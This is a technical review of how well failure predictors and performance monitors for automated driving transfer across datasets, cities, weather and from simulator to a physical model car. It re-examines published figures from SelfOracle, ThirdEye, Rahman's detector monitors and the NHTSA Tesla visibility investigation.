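Hecker and colleagues described their 2018 work as the first attempt to predict the failures of automated driving models. They split about 150,000 video sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts, one for training the policy, one for training the predictor and one for testing both. They don't report holding out any roads, so the same junction may appear in all three parts.

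Their predictor chose when a human should drive, and they compared this with handing over at regular intervals. With the human driving 10 per cent of the time, the predictor increased their measure of safety by 52.5 per cent under the loosest definition of failure and by 6.9 per cent under the strictest. It also did better than predictive uncertainty. But the policy failed mostly at junctions, on sharp corners and in busy urban traffic. A predictor trained on a particular junction could have learned to recognise it, which would not help in another town.

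Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, moved a predictor to a different city but could not measure its accuracy there. Their system looks for cars that an object detector has missed. When the detector finds a car in one frame, a tracking program estimates where the car should be in the next. If the detector finds nothing there, the system records a suspected miss. The system can also find suspected misses by comparing the left and right images from a stereo camera. A classifier then labels each suspected miss as real or false, using about a dozen simple features such as position, size and overlap with other detections.

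The detectors and classifiers were trained on KITTI, a German driving dataset, and run on Oxford RobotCar, a set of recordings from Oxford. With the most accurate detector, the system flagged 6,272 errors in overcast images and 5,798 in about the same number of sunny ones. The Oxford images had no labels, so nobody could check how many of the flagged errors were real or how many errors the system missed.

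The number of flags alone is weak evidence about transfer. More flags could mean that the detector had become worse or that the classifier was raising more false alarms. Fewer flags could mean that the detector was missing more cars completely, because the system cannot flag a car that the detector never finds in any frame. All three detectors found fewer objects in Oxford than in KITTI, so completely missed cars were probably more common in Oxford.

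Ramanagopal and colleagues also trained the whole system on images from a game engine and tested it on KITTI, which has labels, so they could measure accuracy. The average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.94 on KITTI and 0.86 on new game images. But the share of suspected misses that were real was also higher on KITTI, at 87 per cent against 67, and this alone raises precision. The stereo version of the system gives a fairer comparison because that share was 81 per cent in both settings. Its average precision fell from 0.93 on game images to 0.88 on KITTI.

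### From one driving dataset to another

Monitors for object detectors provide the most direct evidence about transfer between real places. They cover only part of the driving task, since a missed car doesn't always lead to a driving error. But the datasets have labels, so researchers can measure a monitor's accuracy in both the original place and the new one.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, trained a classifier to predict whether an object detector's mean average precision (mAP) on a frame will fall below a threshold. A frame's mAP falls when the detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or places them inaccurately. The classifier uses the output of the last layer of the detector's main network.

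They used KITTI and BDD, a large American dataset with more varied weather and lighting. In the cross-dataset tests, they trained both the detector and the classifier on one dataset and tested them on the other. The table gives the classifier's AUROC for two sizes of detector.

| Trained on | Tested on | Smaller detector | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| KITTI | BDD | 0.856 | 0.825 |
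| BDD | BDD | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| BDD | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |

Transfer worked well from KITTI to BDD but badly from BDD to KITTI, even though BDD is the more varied training set. This may be because a detector trained on KITTI fails on BDD for reasons that are easy to recognise, such as darkness or rain, while a detector trained on BDD fails on KITTI for subtler reasons.

In the same study, the area under the precision–recall curve makes the poor result look like a success. When the classifier for the larger detector moved from BDD to KITTI, this area rose from 0.595 to 0.822, even though AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.587. The area rose because bad frames were much more common on KITTI, where the detector's mAP was 0.259, down from 0.499 on BDD. Even ranking frames by the number of detected objects gave an area of 0.736 on KITTI, though its AUROC of 0.447 was worse than guessing.

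The share of bad frames that triggered a warning (recall) also rose, from 52.4 to 81.4 per cent. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the monitor becomes more useful in a new environment. But with an AUROC of 0.587, recall can be this high only if false alarms are common. If the curve of recall against false-alarm rate has the usual bowed shape, the false-alarm rate must be at least 1 + recall − 2 · AUROC. Here that is 1 + 0.814 − 1.174 = 0.64, so the monitor would have raised an alarm on at least 64 per cent of the good frames.

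The choice of features also mattered much more in the new setting. For the smaller detector trained on KITTI, Rahman and colleagues tried six ways of summarising its internal features. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.876 to 0.902 on KITTI, but from 0.605 to 0.856 on BDD. The worst method on BDD used only the highest activation in each channel of the last layer. It had scored 0.887 on KITTI, so results from KITTI alone would have given no reason to avoid it.

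Later that year, the same team reported much better transfer in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020). They trained the detector on one dataset, trained the monitor on the detector's errors on a second, and tested both on a third. Across four arrangements of KITTI, BDD and the Waymo dataset and two types of detector, the AUROC ranged from 0.860 to 0.929.

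Several changes could explain the improvement. The new monitor reads all the layers of the detector's main network instead of just the last one, and it evaluates ten frames at a time. The team also added artificial fog, snow and rain to the training images. Perhaps most importantly, the monitor learned from errors that the detector made on an unfamiliar dataset, which is closer to its eventual job than learning from errors on familiar data. The study didn't test these changes separately. It also has no same-dataset results, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the monitor lost when it moved to a new dataset.

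The exact figures also need some caution. In one arrangement, Rahman and colleagues report 95 per cent recall at a 6.4 per cent false-alarm rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.889, but they report an AUROC of 0.873. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the comparison with the weaker monitors in the study.

One of those weaker monitors used the confidence, overlap and size of the detector's bounding boxes, which are hand-picked features modelled on *Failing to Learn*. Its AUROC was only 0.528 to 0.648. This doesn't show that the original system would have failed in Oxford, because that system was built to identify individual missed cars, while this one rated overall quality across ten frames.

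Detector monitors may also fail to transfer because the most useful signs of error seem to appear in different layers of the detector in different datasets. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) built a monitor that learns how much weight to give each of four detector layers. It gave the most weight to the second layer on KITTI (0.50) and to the third on BDD (0.67). Weights learned on one dataset may therefore suit the other poorly, but Keser and Knoll trained and tested separately within each dataset, so they did not measure this.

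### From one city to another

Datasets differ in their cameras and labelling rules as well as their locations, so comparing results across them does not isolate the effect of location. nuScenes and nuPlan avoid much of this problem because each contains recordings from several cities made for a single project. Researchers have split both datasets by city, but to test policies and forecasts rather than failure predictors.

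*RoCA* (2025) tests driving policies across Boston and Singapore, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) uses the same two cities to test forecasts of where other road users will go. This is a large change because people in Singapore drive on the left.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) leaves out one nuPlan city at a time when adapting a planner. The maximum sideways offset of the planner's plans in Singapore averaged 5.93 metres when Singapore was left out, and 5.40 metres when the training data included Singapore but not Boston. Its plans for Boston were off by about 2 metres or less in both cases. Singapore was therefore harder for this planner whether or not it had trained there, so a predictor tested only in Singapore would face more errors for reasons unrelated to novelty.

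Splitting data by city also keeps similar scenes from appearing in both training and validation. *UniFusion* (2022) points out that the standard nuScenes split has many such scenes, and proposes training on two districts of Singapore and validating on a third district and Boston. Advani and colleagues kept all frames of a scene together when they tested their failure predictor for VAD on nuScenes, but two scenes can still show the same street. This overlap matters for predictors that use a planner's internal features, because Xiong and colleagues found that those features carry structure specific to each recorded sequence.

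Testing whether a failure predictor transfers from Boston to Singapore would not need much new data, because Advani and colleagues have released failure labels for 61,432 samples from VAD and a lane-mapping network. Researchers could refit the VAD predictor on scenes from one city and test it on the other.

The closest test is of models that forecast other vehicles' movements. *Shifts* (2021) trains these models on recordings from Moscow without rain or snow, then tests them in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, where some recordings include rain or snow. For one group of five models, the average forecast error, weighted by the models' confidence, rose from 1.03 metres in Moscow to 1.30 metres in the new cities.

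The models' uncertainty barely distinguished recordings in the new cities from those in Moscow, with an AUROC between 0.509 and 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. *Shifts* suggests that traffic may be so unpredictable everywhere that the extra uncertainty from a new city is hard to see. A car that relied on this signal would seldom have detected that its surroundings were unfamiliar, although its forecasts were about a quarter worse there.

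This doesn't rule out useful failure prediction, because uncertainty might still identify the worst forecasts within each city. *Shifts* measures how well uncertainty ranks errors, but it pools recordings from old and new cities. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a newer method on the same dataset, but it measures how well the method detects the shift, not how well it predicts errors.

### Diagnosing a policy in Boston and testing it in Singapore

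*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Boston data to make predictions about driving policies, then tests those predictions in Singapore. Its method, the Check-Up, describes a policy's general behaviour before deployment and does not raise alarms on the road. The study is still relevant to transfer because the researchers fixed their predictions before computing any Singapore results.

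The Check-Up starts with real nuScenes frames in which a pedestrian is near the car's path. It makes two edited copies of each frame, one with the pedestrian deleted and one darkened to resemble night. The policy plans a path for the original and both copies. Differences between the plans show what the policy is reacting to.

Yang and colleagues derive five measures from these plans:

- Exposure is how far the policy plans to drive compared with the human driver.
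- Hazard sensitivity is how much safer the plan becomes when the policy can see a pedestrian in danger.
- Scaling is whether this benefit grows with the danger.
- Specificity is how little the plan changes when a pedestrian who needs no reaction disappears.
- The lighting ratio compares the effect of deleting the pedestrian with the effect of darkening the image.

The researchers diagnosed six policies, but they replaced one with a newer version after finalizing their predictions, so the formal test covers the other five. The test used 88 frames from Boston and 148 from Singapore. Four of the seven predictions held.

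| Prediction based on Boston | Held in Singapore? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening changes every policy's plan more than deleting the pedestrian does | Yes | The lighting ratio was below 1 for every policy |
| Hazard sensitivity stays below 0.15 | No | Confidence intervals for two policies reached 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Policies keep their order on exposure | Yes | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Policies keep their order on specificity | Yes | Rank correlation 0.60 |
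| More than 70% of values stay within their Boston confidence intervals | No | 60% did |
| Policies whose plans change in less similar directions under the two edits differ less between cities | No | Rank correlation −0.90, the opposite of the prediction |
| SimLingo collides most, with or without the pedestrian visible | Yes | Deleting the pedestrian changed its collision rate by 2.7 points |

The order of the policies carried over better than the exact values. This resembles a failure predictor whose ranking transfers but whose threshold doesn't, although the Check-Up ranks policies and a failure predictor ranks moments. The evidence for specificity is fairly weak. With only five policies, 21 of the 120 possible orders would give a rank correlation of at least 0.60, though the prediction also required SimLingo to come last.

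The policies' levels of risk changed more than their ranking. Yang and colleagues also counted how often each policy's plan brought the car within 1.5 seconds of a pedestrian. The share of such scenes rose from 3.2 per cent in right-hand traffic to 13.4 per cent in Singapore for DiffusionDrive, the safest policy by this measure, and fell from 61.3 to 56.1 per cent for SimLingo, the least safe. The Singapore scenes came from a different dataset, so driving on the left may not be the only cause of these changes.

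In an unplanned analysis, specificity in Boston predicted which policies would keep clear of pedestrians in Singapore, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A count of pedestrian collisions on the nuScenes frames, which requires no edited images, did almost as well, at 0.81. Standard benchmark scores did much worse, at 0.43 or below.

The properties also differ in how much local data it takes to measure them. About 14 frames were enough to establish the lighting result for every policy, and 51 were enough to show that four of the policies planned to drive much less or much further than a human. Measuring hazard sensitivity usually took hundreds, because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. The moments that would show whether a failure predictor works in a new city are similarly rare.

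## Does a predictor keep working in rain, snow, fog and darkness?

In simulation, predictors built on sunny driving caught most of the failures that bad weather caused. But in the first large experiment, the alarm was also on for about half of the safe driving in bad weather, and later studies on the same simulator seem to have counted false alarms only in sunshine. Researchers have done far less testing in real bad weather, where the evidence comes from object detectors and a group of crashes. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured both the recall and the false-alarm rate of a driving failure predictor in real rain, snow, fog or darkness.

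### SelfOracle's 72 drives

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested SelfOracle on three steering networks: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network drove two laps of three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 drives. The conditions were the simulator's default sunny weather, rain, snow, fog, a cycle of day and night, and that cycle combined separately with rain, snow and fog.

The policies and autoencoders learned only from images recorded in default weather, although the researchers artificially varied features such as brightness and shadow in 60 per cent of them. The training recordings covered ten laps of each of the same three tracks, so the experiment tests new conditions on familiar roads. Every policy could drive several laps in default weather without a failure, so the added weather and darkness probably caused nearly all the failures in the test.

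The intensity of the weather rose and fell on a 60-second cycle, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles a second. A car could therefore take the same bend in light rain on one lap and heavy rain on the next.

After each drive, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues divided the recording into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. If the car leaves the road at frame 1,000, frames 950 to 999 are a reaction period, when an alarm would be too late to count. SelfOracle's alarm counts as a warning only if it comes in the pre-failure window, frames 920 to 949, which is 4.6 to 7.3 seconds before the failure at eleven frames a second. The researchers ignored the 60 frames after the failure, called the healing period, because the simulator was putting the car back on the road.

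A failure that follows too soon after another has no pre-failure window of its own. This may be why the dataset contains 765 failures but the results cover only 526 pre-failure windows. If so, the missing failures come from the worst stretches, where the car failed repeatedly.

The table gives results for DAVE-2 with a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its short codes. The two settings are the false-alarm rates that the gamma threshold should produce in ordinary driving.

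| Setting | False-alarm rate, ordinary conditions | False-alarm rate, unseen conditions | Recall, unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2% | 13.4% | 76% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 55% |

In ordinary conditions, the threshold kept false alarms below the intended rate. In unseen conditions, the false-alarm rate was about three times as high at the 5 per cent setting and about nineteen times as high at the 1 per cent setting. Epoch's results were similar. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.9 to 14.5 per cent at the 5 per cent setting.

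Stocco, Calzana and colleagues call the increase moderate. They point out that the altered tracks look very different from the training tracks even when the weather is too mild to cause a failure.

### How long the alarm stayed on

The published false-alarm rates understate how often the alarm was on, because a run of consecutive false alarms counts only once. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues reason that the first alarm would have started a countermeasure, so further alarms would have no effect.

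Their counts make it possible to estimate how many windows this rule removed. One of the other autoencoders raised no alarms at the 1 per cent setting, so it lost no windows, and its results show that the DAVE-2 drives contained 4,282 safe windows in unseen conditions. At the 5 per cent setting, the variational autoencoder has 304 counted false alarms and 1,970 windows without an alarm, so the rule must have removed the other 2,008 windows as repeated false alarms. The alarm was therefore on in 2,312 of the 4,282 safe windows, or 54 per cent. The same calculation for the 1 per cent setting gives 31 per cent.

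The average false alarm at the 5 per cent setting therefore lasted between seven and eight windows, or about 20 seconds. That is a third of the weather cycle, which suggests that the alarm came on as the weather worsened and stayed on until it improved.

The counting rule makes sense for a car that hands control to a human at the first alarm, because the driver is interrupted only once. But it hides how poorly the score separates dangerous moments from safe ones in the same weather. An alarm that was on at random 54 per cent of the time would catch about 54 per cent of the failures, so a recall of 76 per cent is modestly better than chance.

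The rule probably affects the AUROC too. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues report 0.902 for this combination, but if every safe window counts, the two settings give a recall of 55 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 31 per cent, and a recall of 76 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 54 per cent. An ROC curve through those two points can have an area of at most about 0.80, and joining them with straight lines gives 0.64.

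### What the 77 per cent headline leaves out

SelfOracle's headline figures, 77 per cent recall up to six seconds ahead and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions, come from different thresholds. Across all three policies, the variational autoencoder reached 77 per cent recall at the 5 per cent threshold, where its false-alarm rate was 4.6 per cent in ordinary conditions and 11.9 per cent in unseen ones. At the 1 per cent threshold, its recall was 56 per cent.

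Stocco, Calzana and colleagues were surprised that prediction hardly got worse when they tried to predict failures further ahead, and they advise caution about this result. Because the simulated weather changes smoothly, a frame six seconds before a failure contains nearly as much rain as the frame just before it. SelfOracle could therefore score well by detecting heavy rain rather than anything specific to the coming failure.

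A threshold set in sunny weather can fit other conditions badly, as it did for two of the other networks that Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tried. One, an LSTM, predicts each frame from the frames before it. Its AUROC across the three policies was 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924. But with the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, its recall was only 10 per cent, against the autoencoder's 77 per cent. The threshold was already too high in ordinary conditions, where it produced no false alarms instead of the intended 5 per cent.

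The other, a convolutional autoencoder, raised false alarms in 2.2 per cent of windows in ordinary conditions but in only 0.5 per cent in unseen ones, or about 1.5 per cent with repeated alarms included. Dark and foggy images contain little detail, which may have lowered many of its scores. Its recall was 4 per cent, so despite its low false-alarm rate it would have given almost no protection in the rain.

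### Attention maps and disagreement between networks

Two later studies used the same simulator with DAVE-2 as the only type of policy. Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye, which monitors the policy's attention maps, and Grewal and colleagues tested predictive uncertainty. Both used three sets of drives:

- Strong weather consists of 21 drives from the SelfOracle experiment, in which the sky also darkens.
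- Mild weather consists of 30 one-lap drives in rain, snow or fog, at ten intensities each, without the darker sky.
- Damaged policies consists of 20 laps in sunshine, driven by versions of DAVE-2 that the researchers had deliberately trained badly.

The last set provides no evidence about weather, but it strongly influences the headline results. ThirdEye's headline result is that it predicts up to 98 per cent of failures, but damaged policies caused 66 per cent of the 349 failures in the study, and weather caused only about 119.

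All the thresholds were calculated from sunny laps using the same gamma method. Stocco and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent with both predictors. Grewal and colleagues reported each predictor's results at the threshold where it performed best. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Study | Predictor | Intended false-alarm rate | Strong weather | Mild weather | Damaged policies |
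|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues | ThirdEye | 5% | 30 / 100 | 34 / 96 | 69 / 100 |
| Stocco and colleagues | SelfOracle | 5% | 23 / 87 | 23 / 98 | 48 / 74 |
| Grewal and colleagues | ThirdEye | 5% | 19 / 94 | 12 / 75 | 43 / 95 |
| Grewal and colleagues | SelfOracle | 1% | 72 / 95 | 44 / 84 | 65 / 57 |
| Grewal and colleagues | Dropout, 32 runs | 1% | 22 / 96 | 26 / 83 | 63 / 95 |
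| Grewal and colleagues | Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 42 / 100 | 91 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| Grewal and colleagues | Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 | 98 / 93 |

The dropout and ensemble rows are the two measures of predictive uncertainty. Even the ensemble of 5 had higher recall than SelfOracle in both kinds of weather, and it took 2.5 milliseconds per image on the test computer, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as the ensembles, which could delay its warnings.

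The precision figures are harder to interpret because, in both papers, the method description says that false alarms were counted on sunny laps, while the results section says that precision was measured in anomalous conditions. The perfect score of the ensemble of 50 fits the first description better. To get that score in anomalous conditions, the ensemble needed to warn of every failure without a single false alarm in heavy snow or darkness.

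If the two studies counted false alarms only in sunshine, they don't show how often these predictors raise an alarm in rain that the driving policy can handle, and the original SelfOracle experiment is the only one of the three that measured false alarms in bad weather. A predictor that raised an alarm continuously in any rain, and never in sunshine, would then score 100 per cent on both measures.

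The two studies also disagree about which existing predictor is better in bad weather. Stocco and colleagues combine precision P and recall R into a single score that gives recall more weight:

F₃ = 10·P·R / (9·P + R)

In strong weather, the reported F₃ is 80 per cent for ThirdEye and 33 for SelfOracle. But SelfOracle's precision of 23 and recall of 87 give an F₃ of 68, so the 33 looks like a mistake. Using 68 instead would cut ThirdEye's lead in strong weather from 47 points to 12. It would also raise SelfOracle's average over the three sets of drives from 57 to about 69, compared with 85 for ThirdEye.

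Grewal and colleagues found the opposite order, with 92 for SelfOracle and 66 for ThirdEye in strong weather. The threshold explains part of this difference. They used the 1 per cent setting for SelfOracle, and reducing false alarms to a fifth would by itself raise a precision of 23 per cent to about 60. They also matched the length of the detection window to each recording's frame rate, whereas the earlier studies used a fixed number of frames. Because choices like these can reverse the order, the results don't settle whether camera images or attention maps give better warnings in bad weather.

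The ensembles' advantage is probably more robust, because they did well at every threshold that Grewal and colleagues tried. But the ensembles scored recordings of other DAVE-2 models driving, so disagreement among their members shows how hard the images were for networks of this type, rather than how uncertain the failing policy was.

### Shorter warnings in mild weather

Mild weather reduced the warning time more than strong weather did. The next table shows the recall Grewal and colleagues measured for warnings one second and three seconds before a failure.

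| Predictor | Strong weather, 1 s | Strong weather, 3 s | Mild weather, 1 s | Mild weather, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 93% | 96% | 100% | 63% |
| SelfOracle | 100% | 89% | 98% | 62% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 93% | 87% | 62% |

In severe weather, scores were probably high for long stretches, so there was usually an alarm three seconds before a failure whether or not the predictor had detected anything specific to that failure. In mild weather, the scores seem to have risen later, and these predictors missed 30 to 38 per cent of failures by Grewal and colleagues' three-second standard.

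Stocco and colleagues found a much smaller decline for ThirdEye in mild weather, from 99 per cent at one second to 94 per cent at three. They used different detection windows, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### Detector confidence in real bad weather

Simulated rain in these experiments is moving particles and sometimes a darker sky. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens and makes the road reflect headlights. The best recent evidence from real images is about object detectors' confidence, which a failure predictor could use as its score.

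In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the American dataset BDD. They tested the detectors, without adjusting them, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Three belong to the YOLO family, which finds all objects in a single pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object, and DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

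To check whether confidence matched accuracy, they sorted detections into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in bin m, N is the total number of detections, and the other terms are the share of correct detections and the average confidence in that bin. If the average confidence in a bin is 0.8 but only 60 per cent of its detections are correct, the bin's error is 0.2.

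The table shows the calibration error in each condition. The percentage in brackets is the loss of detection accuracy (mean average precision) compared with clear weather.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 (0%) | 0.014 (29%) | 0.015 (24%) | 0.014 (58%) |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 (0%) | 0.016 (25%) | 0.017 (23%) | 0.014 (53%) |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 (0%) | 0.016 (24%) | 0.016 (24%) | 0.014 (54%) |
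| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 (0%) | 0.284 (19%) | 0.237 (16%) | 0.256 (50%) |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 (3%) | 0.548 (35%) | 0.539 (24%) | 0.579 (63%) |

The YOLO detectors' calibration error, the gap between their confidence and the share of their detections that were correct, was slightly lower in every kind of bad weather than in clear weather. It was slightly lower even at night, when the detectors lost more than half their accuracy.

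The confidence scores of Faster R-CNN and DETR were already unreliable in clear weather and became even less reliable in all four new conditions. The error formula doesn't show whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident. But DETR's precision at night was only 6 to 35 per cent, depending on the type of object, so an error of 0.579 almost certainly means it was far too confident.

Faster R-CNN also kept a larger share of its clear-weather accuracy than any other detector. A detector that loses relatively little accuracy in bad weather may therefore still give a poor indication of when it is wrong.

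Calibration is seriously limited as a warning sign because it covers only the objects a detector reports. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 36 per cent at night, but its calibration error fell from 0.021 to 0.014. A missed pedestrian has no confidence value, so a predictor that relied on confidence alone could treat a street as safe when the detector had missed many pedestrians.

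The average is also weighted by the number of detections, so a detector that produces many low-confidence boxes, few of them correct, can have a small calibration error even if its few confident detections are often wrong. Mahin and colleagues don't report the error separately for confident detections, which matter most to a planner.

Some of the accuracy loss may come from differences in roads rather than weather, because the two datasets differ in both and Mahin and colleagues did not test the detectors on clear-weather images from ACDC. They also weighted cars, buses, trucks and people equally, although the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. For cars alone, the loss at night was between 22 and 34 per cent.

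Real fog hardly reduced the accuracy of any detector. A novelty-based predictor, such as an autoencoder trained on clear days, might well have raised alarms throughout the same foggy images, and most of those alarms would have been false.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied several weather settings and found that fog density and the height of the sun affected object detection most. It used the spread of predictions across an ensemble of detectors as its warning signal. In one case study, the spread was also high in clear weather, because something partly hid a stop sign and delayed its detection. This is encouraging for ensembles, because their disagreement can reflect a specific difficulty in the scene as well as unfamiliar weather.

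### Tesla's visibility warnings

Some cars on public roads already have a narrow kind of failure predictor that looks only for poor visibility. After Tesla began switching to cameras alone in 2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to warn the driver when the camera images are no longer clear enough for Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's FSD was in use in reduced visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) finds that in these crashes the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

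Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis identified only three of the nine crashes that the update might have affected if the cars had had it.

These crashes can't provide a recall figure. If an alert prompts a driver to take over in time, there is no crash to report, so the sample leaves out the system's successes. It may also leave out some failures, because NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. A false-alarm rate would require the number of alerts on drives that ended safely.

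The investigation is also mainly about glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and then to alert the driver. For each crash, it asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. Tesla's answers could provide the first lead times for such a system in real bad weather. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*, the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million when it began.

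## Do failure predictions made in a simulator hold for a physical car?

Simulated tests can help predict which conditions will make a small physical car fail. But no published study seems to have built an alarm in a simulator that predicts failures during driving, then measured its recall and false-alarm rate on a physical car. The closest experiment used the driving policy's uncertainty in simulation to identify 21 of 25 failures that had not occurred there. Later work suggests that an alarm might not transfer as well, because the same driving software can fail every time in a simulator and never on the physical car, or the reverse.

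*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) notes that researchers have assessed many of the leading monitoring tools only in simulators. This had apparently changed little by September 2026, when Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, still illustrated failure prediction with the simulator results for SelfOracle, ThirdEye and predictive uncertainty.

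### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Mind the Gap!*, between a Donkey Car and its digital twin. The Donkey Car is an open-source, 1:16-scale radio-controlled car that a neural network can steer, and the twin is a simulation of that particular car and its surroundings. The physical track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. To build the twin, they imported a high-resolution photograph of the track into the simulator and matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate. Nothing else moved on the track, and the car only had to follow the middle line at up to 5 km/h.

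The driving policies were DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, the same three designs as in the SelfOracle experiment. Stocco and colleagues trained each design twice, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 physical laps, all driven by a person. Because the simulated and physical cars used different networks, any difference between their results could come partly from the networks. All six networks drove 50 laps in normal conditions without leaving the track.

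The simulator reports how far the car is from the middle of the track, but the physical car records only images, steering and throttle, so the researchers had to estimate its position from the images. They used CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style into another, to make 5,362 simulated images with known positions look like photographs from the physical car. They then trained another network to estimate the car's position from the translated images. To test it, they placed the physical car by hand at known positions and took 6,638 photographs. The average error was 2.3 centimetres, or about 4 per cent of the track's width. The car stood still for these photographs, so the test doesn't show whether motion blur makes the estimates worse.

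### Ordinary laps

The next table shows how much the simulator and the physical car differed over the 50 normal laps. Each effect size is the difference between the two averages relative to the spread of the values.

| Measure | DAVE-2 | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Lateral position | Small | Large | Negligible |
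| Predictive uncertainty | Negligible | Small | Large |

The physical car steered through the same range of angles as the simulated car but followed a less smooth path, with sharper turns and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest this is because real images are noisier and the car's mechanical parts respond with a delay. If they had compared only steering angles, they would have concluded that the simulator reproduced the car's driving.

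Predictive uncertainty, measured with dropout, was generally higher on the physical car than in the simulator. The network ran 64 times per image in the simulator but only 16 times on the physical car. Fewer runs make each estimate noisier but don't raise it on average, so the difference in runs can't explain the increase.

The increase could make an alarm threshold set in the simulator produce more false alarms on the physical car. By the usual convention, a large effect is a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. Real uncertainty scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, and Stocco and colleagues did not test a threshold in this way. A threshold set in the simulator might work for the DAVE-2 policy in normal driving but give frequent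 false alarms for the Epoch policy.

### Failures in 642 one-lap tests

Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images during driving to make the cars fail. They used 19 corruptions, including blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, each at five levels. They also used adversarial patterns, which are faint images calculated to push a particular network's steering to one side. Each policy drove one lap in each world with each alteration, for a total of 570 laps with corruptions and 72 with adversarial patterns.

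Each lap received a severity score. A completed lap scores 0, a lap on which the car leaves the track but recovers scores 2 to 6, and a lap on which it leaves and does not recover scores 11 to 15. Within each range, a failure earlier on the track scores higher.

| Settings | Same severity | Worse on the physical car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 with corruptions | 165 (58%) | 76 (27%) | 44 (15%) |
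| 36 with adversarial patterns | 20 (56%) | 0 | 16 (44%) |

With corruptions, the physical car failed on 206 of 285 laps, slightly more than the 197 in simulation. The two cars differed more in how often they recovered. The simulated car got back on the track after 45 of its 197 failures (23 per cent), and the physical car after only 15 of its 206 (7 per cent).

The size of the gap also depended on the type of corruption. These are the results for DAVE-2:

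| Corruption | Laps per world | Completed, simulation | Completed, physical | Average severity, simulation | Average severity, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Luminance | 15 | 7 | 1 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Noise | 20 | 5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Weather | 20 | 1 | 4 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| Lower resolution | 15 | 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Blur and luminance changes (brightness, contrast and colour saturation) were roughly twice as severe on the physical car, while artificial weather was slightly less harmful there. The DAVE-2 policy did worse on the physical car in 36 settings and worse in simulation in 10, but for the Epoch policy the figures were 11 and 16. An engineer therefore couldn't correct for the gap by assuming that the physical car always does somewhat worse.

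Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, because each setting ran only once in each world. In the later study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, one driving system failed on four of eight physical runs of the same course. At that failure rate, even two runs in the same world would agree only about half the time.

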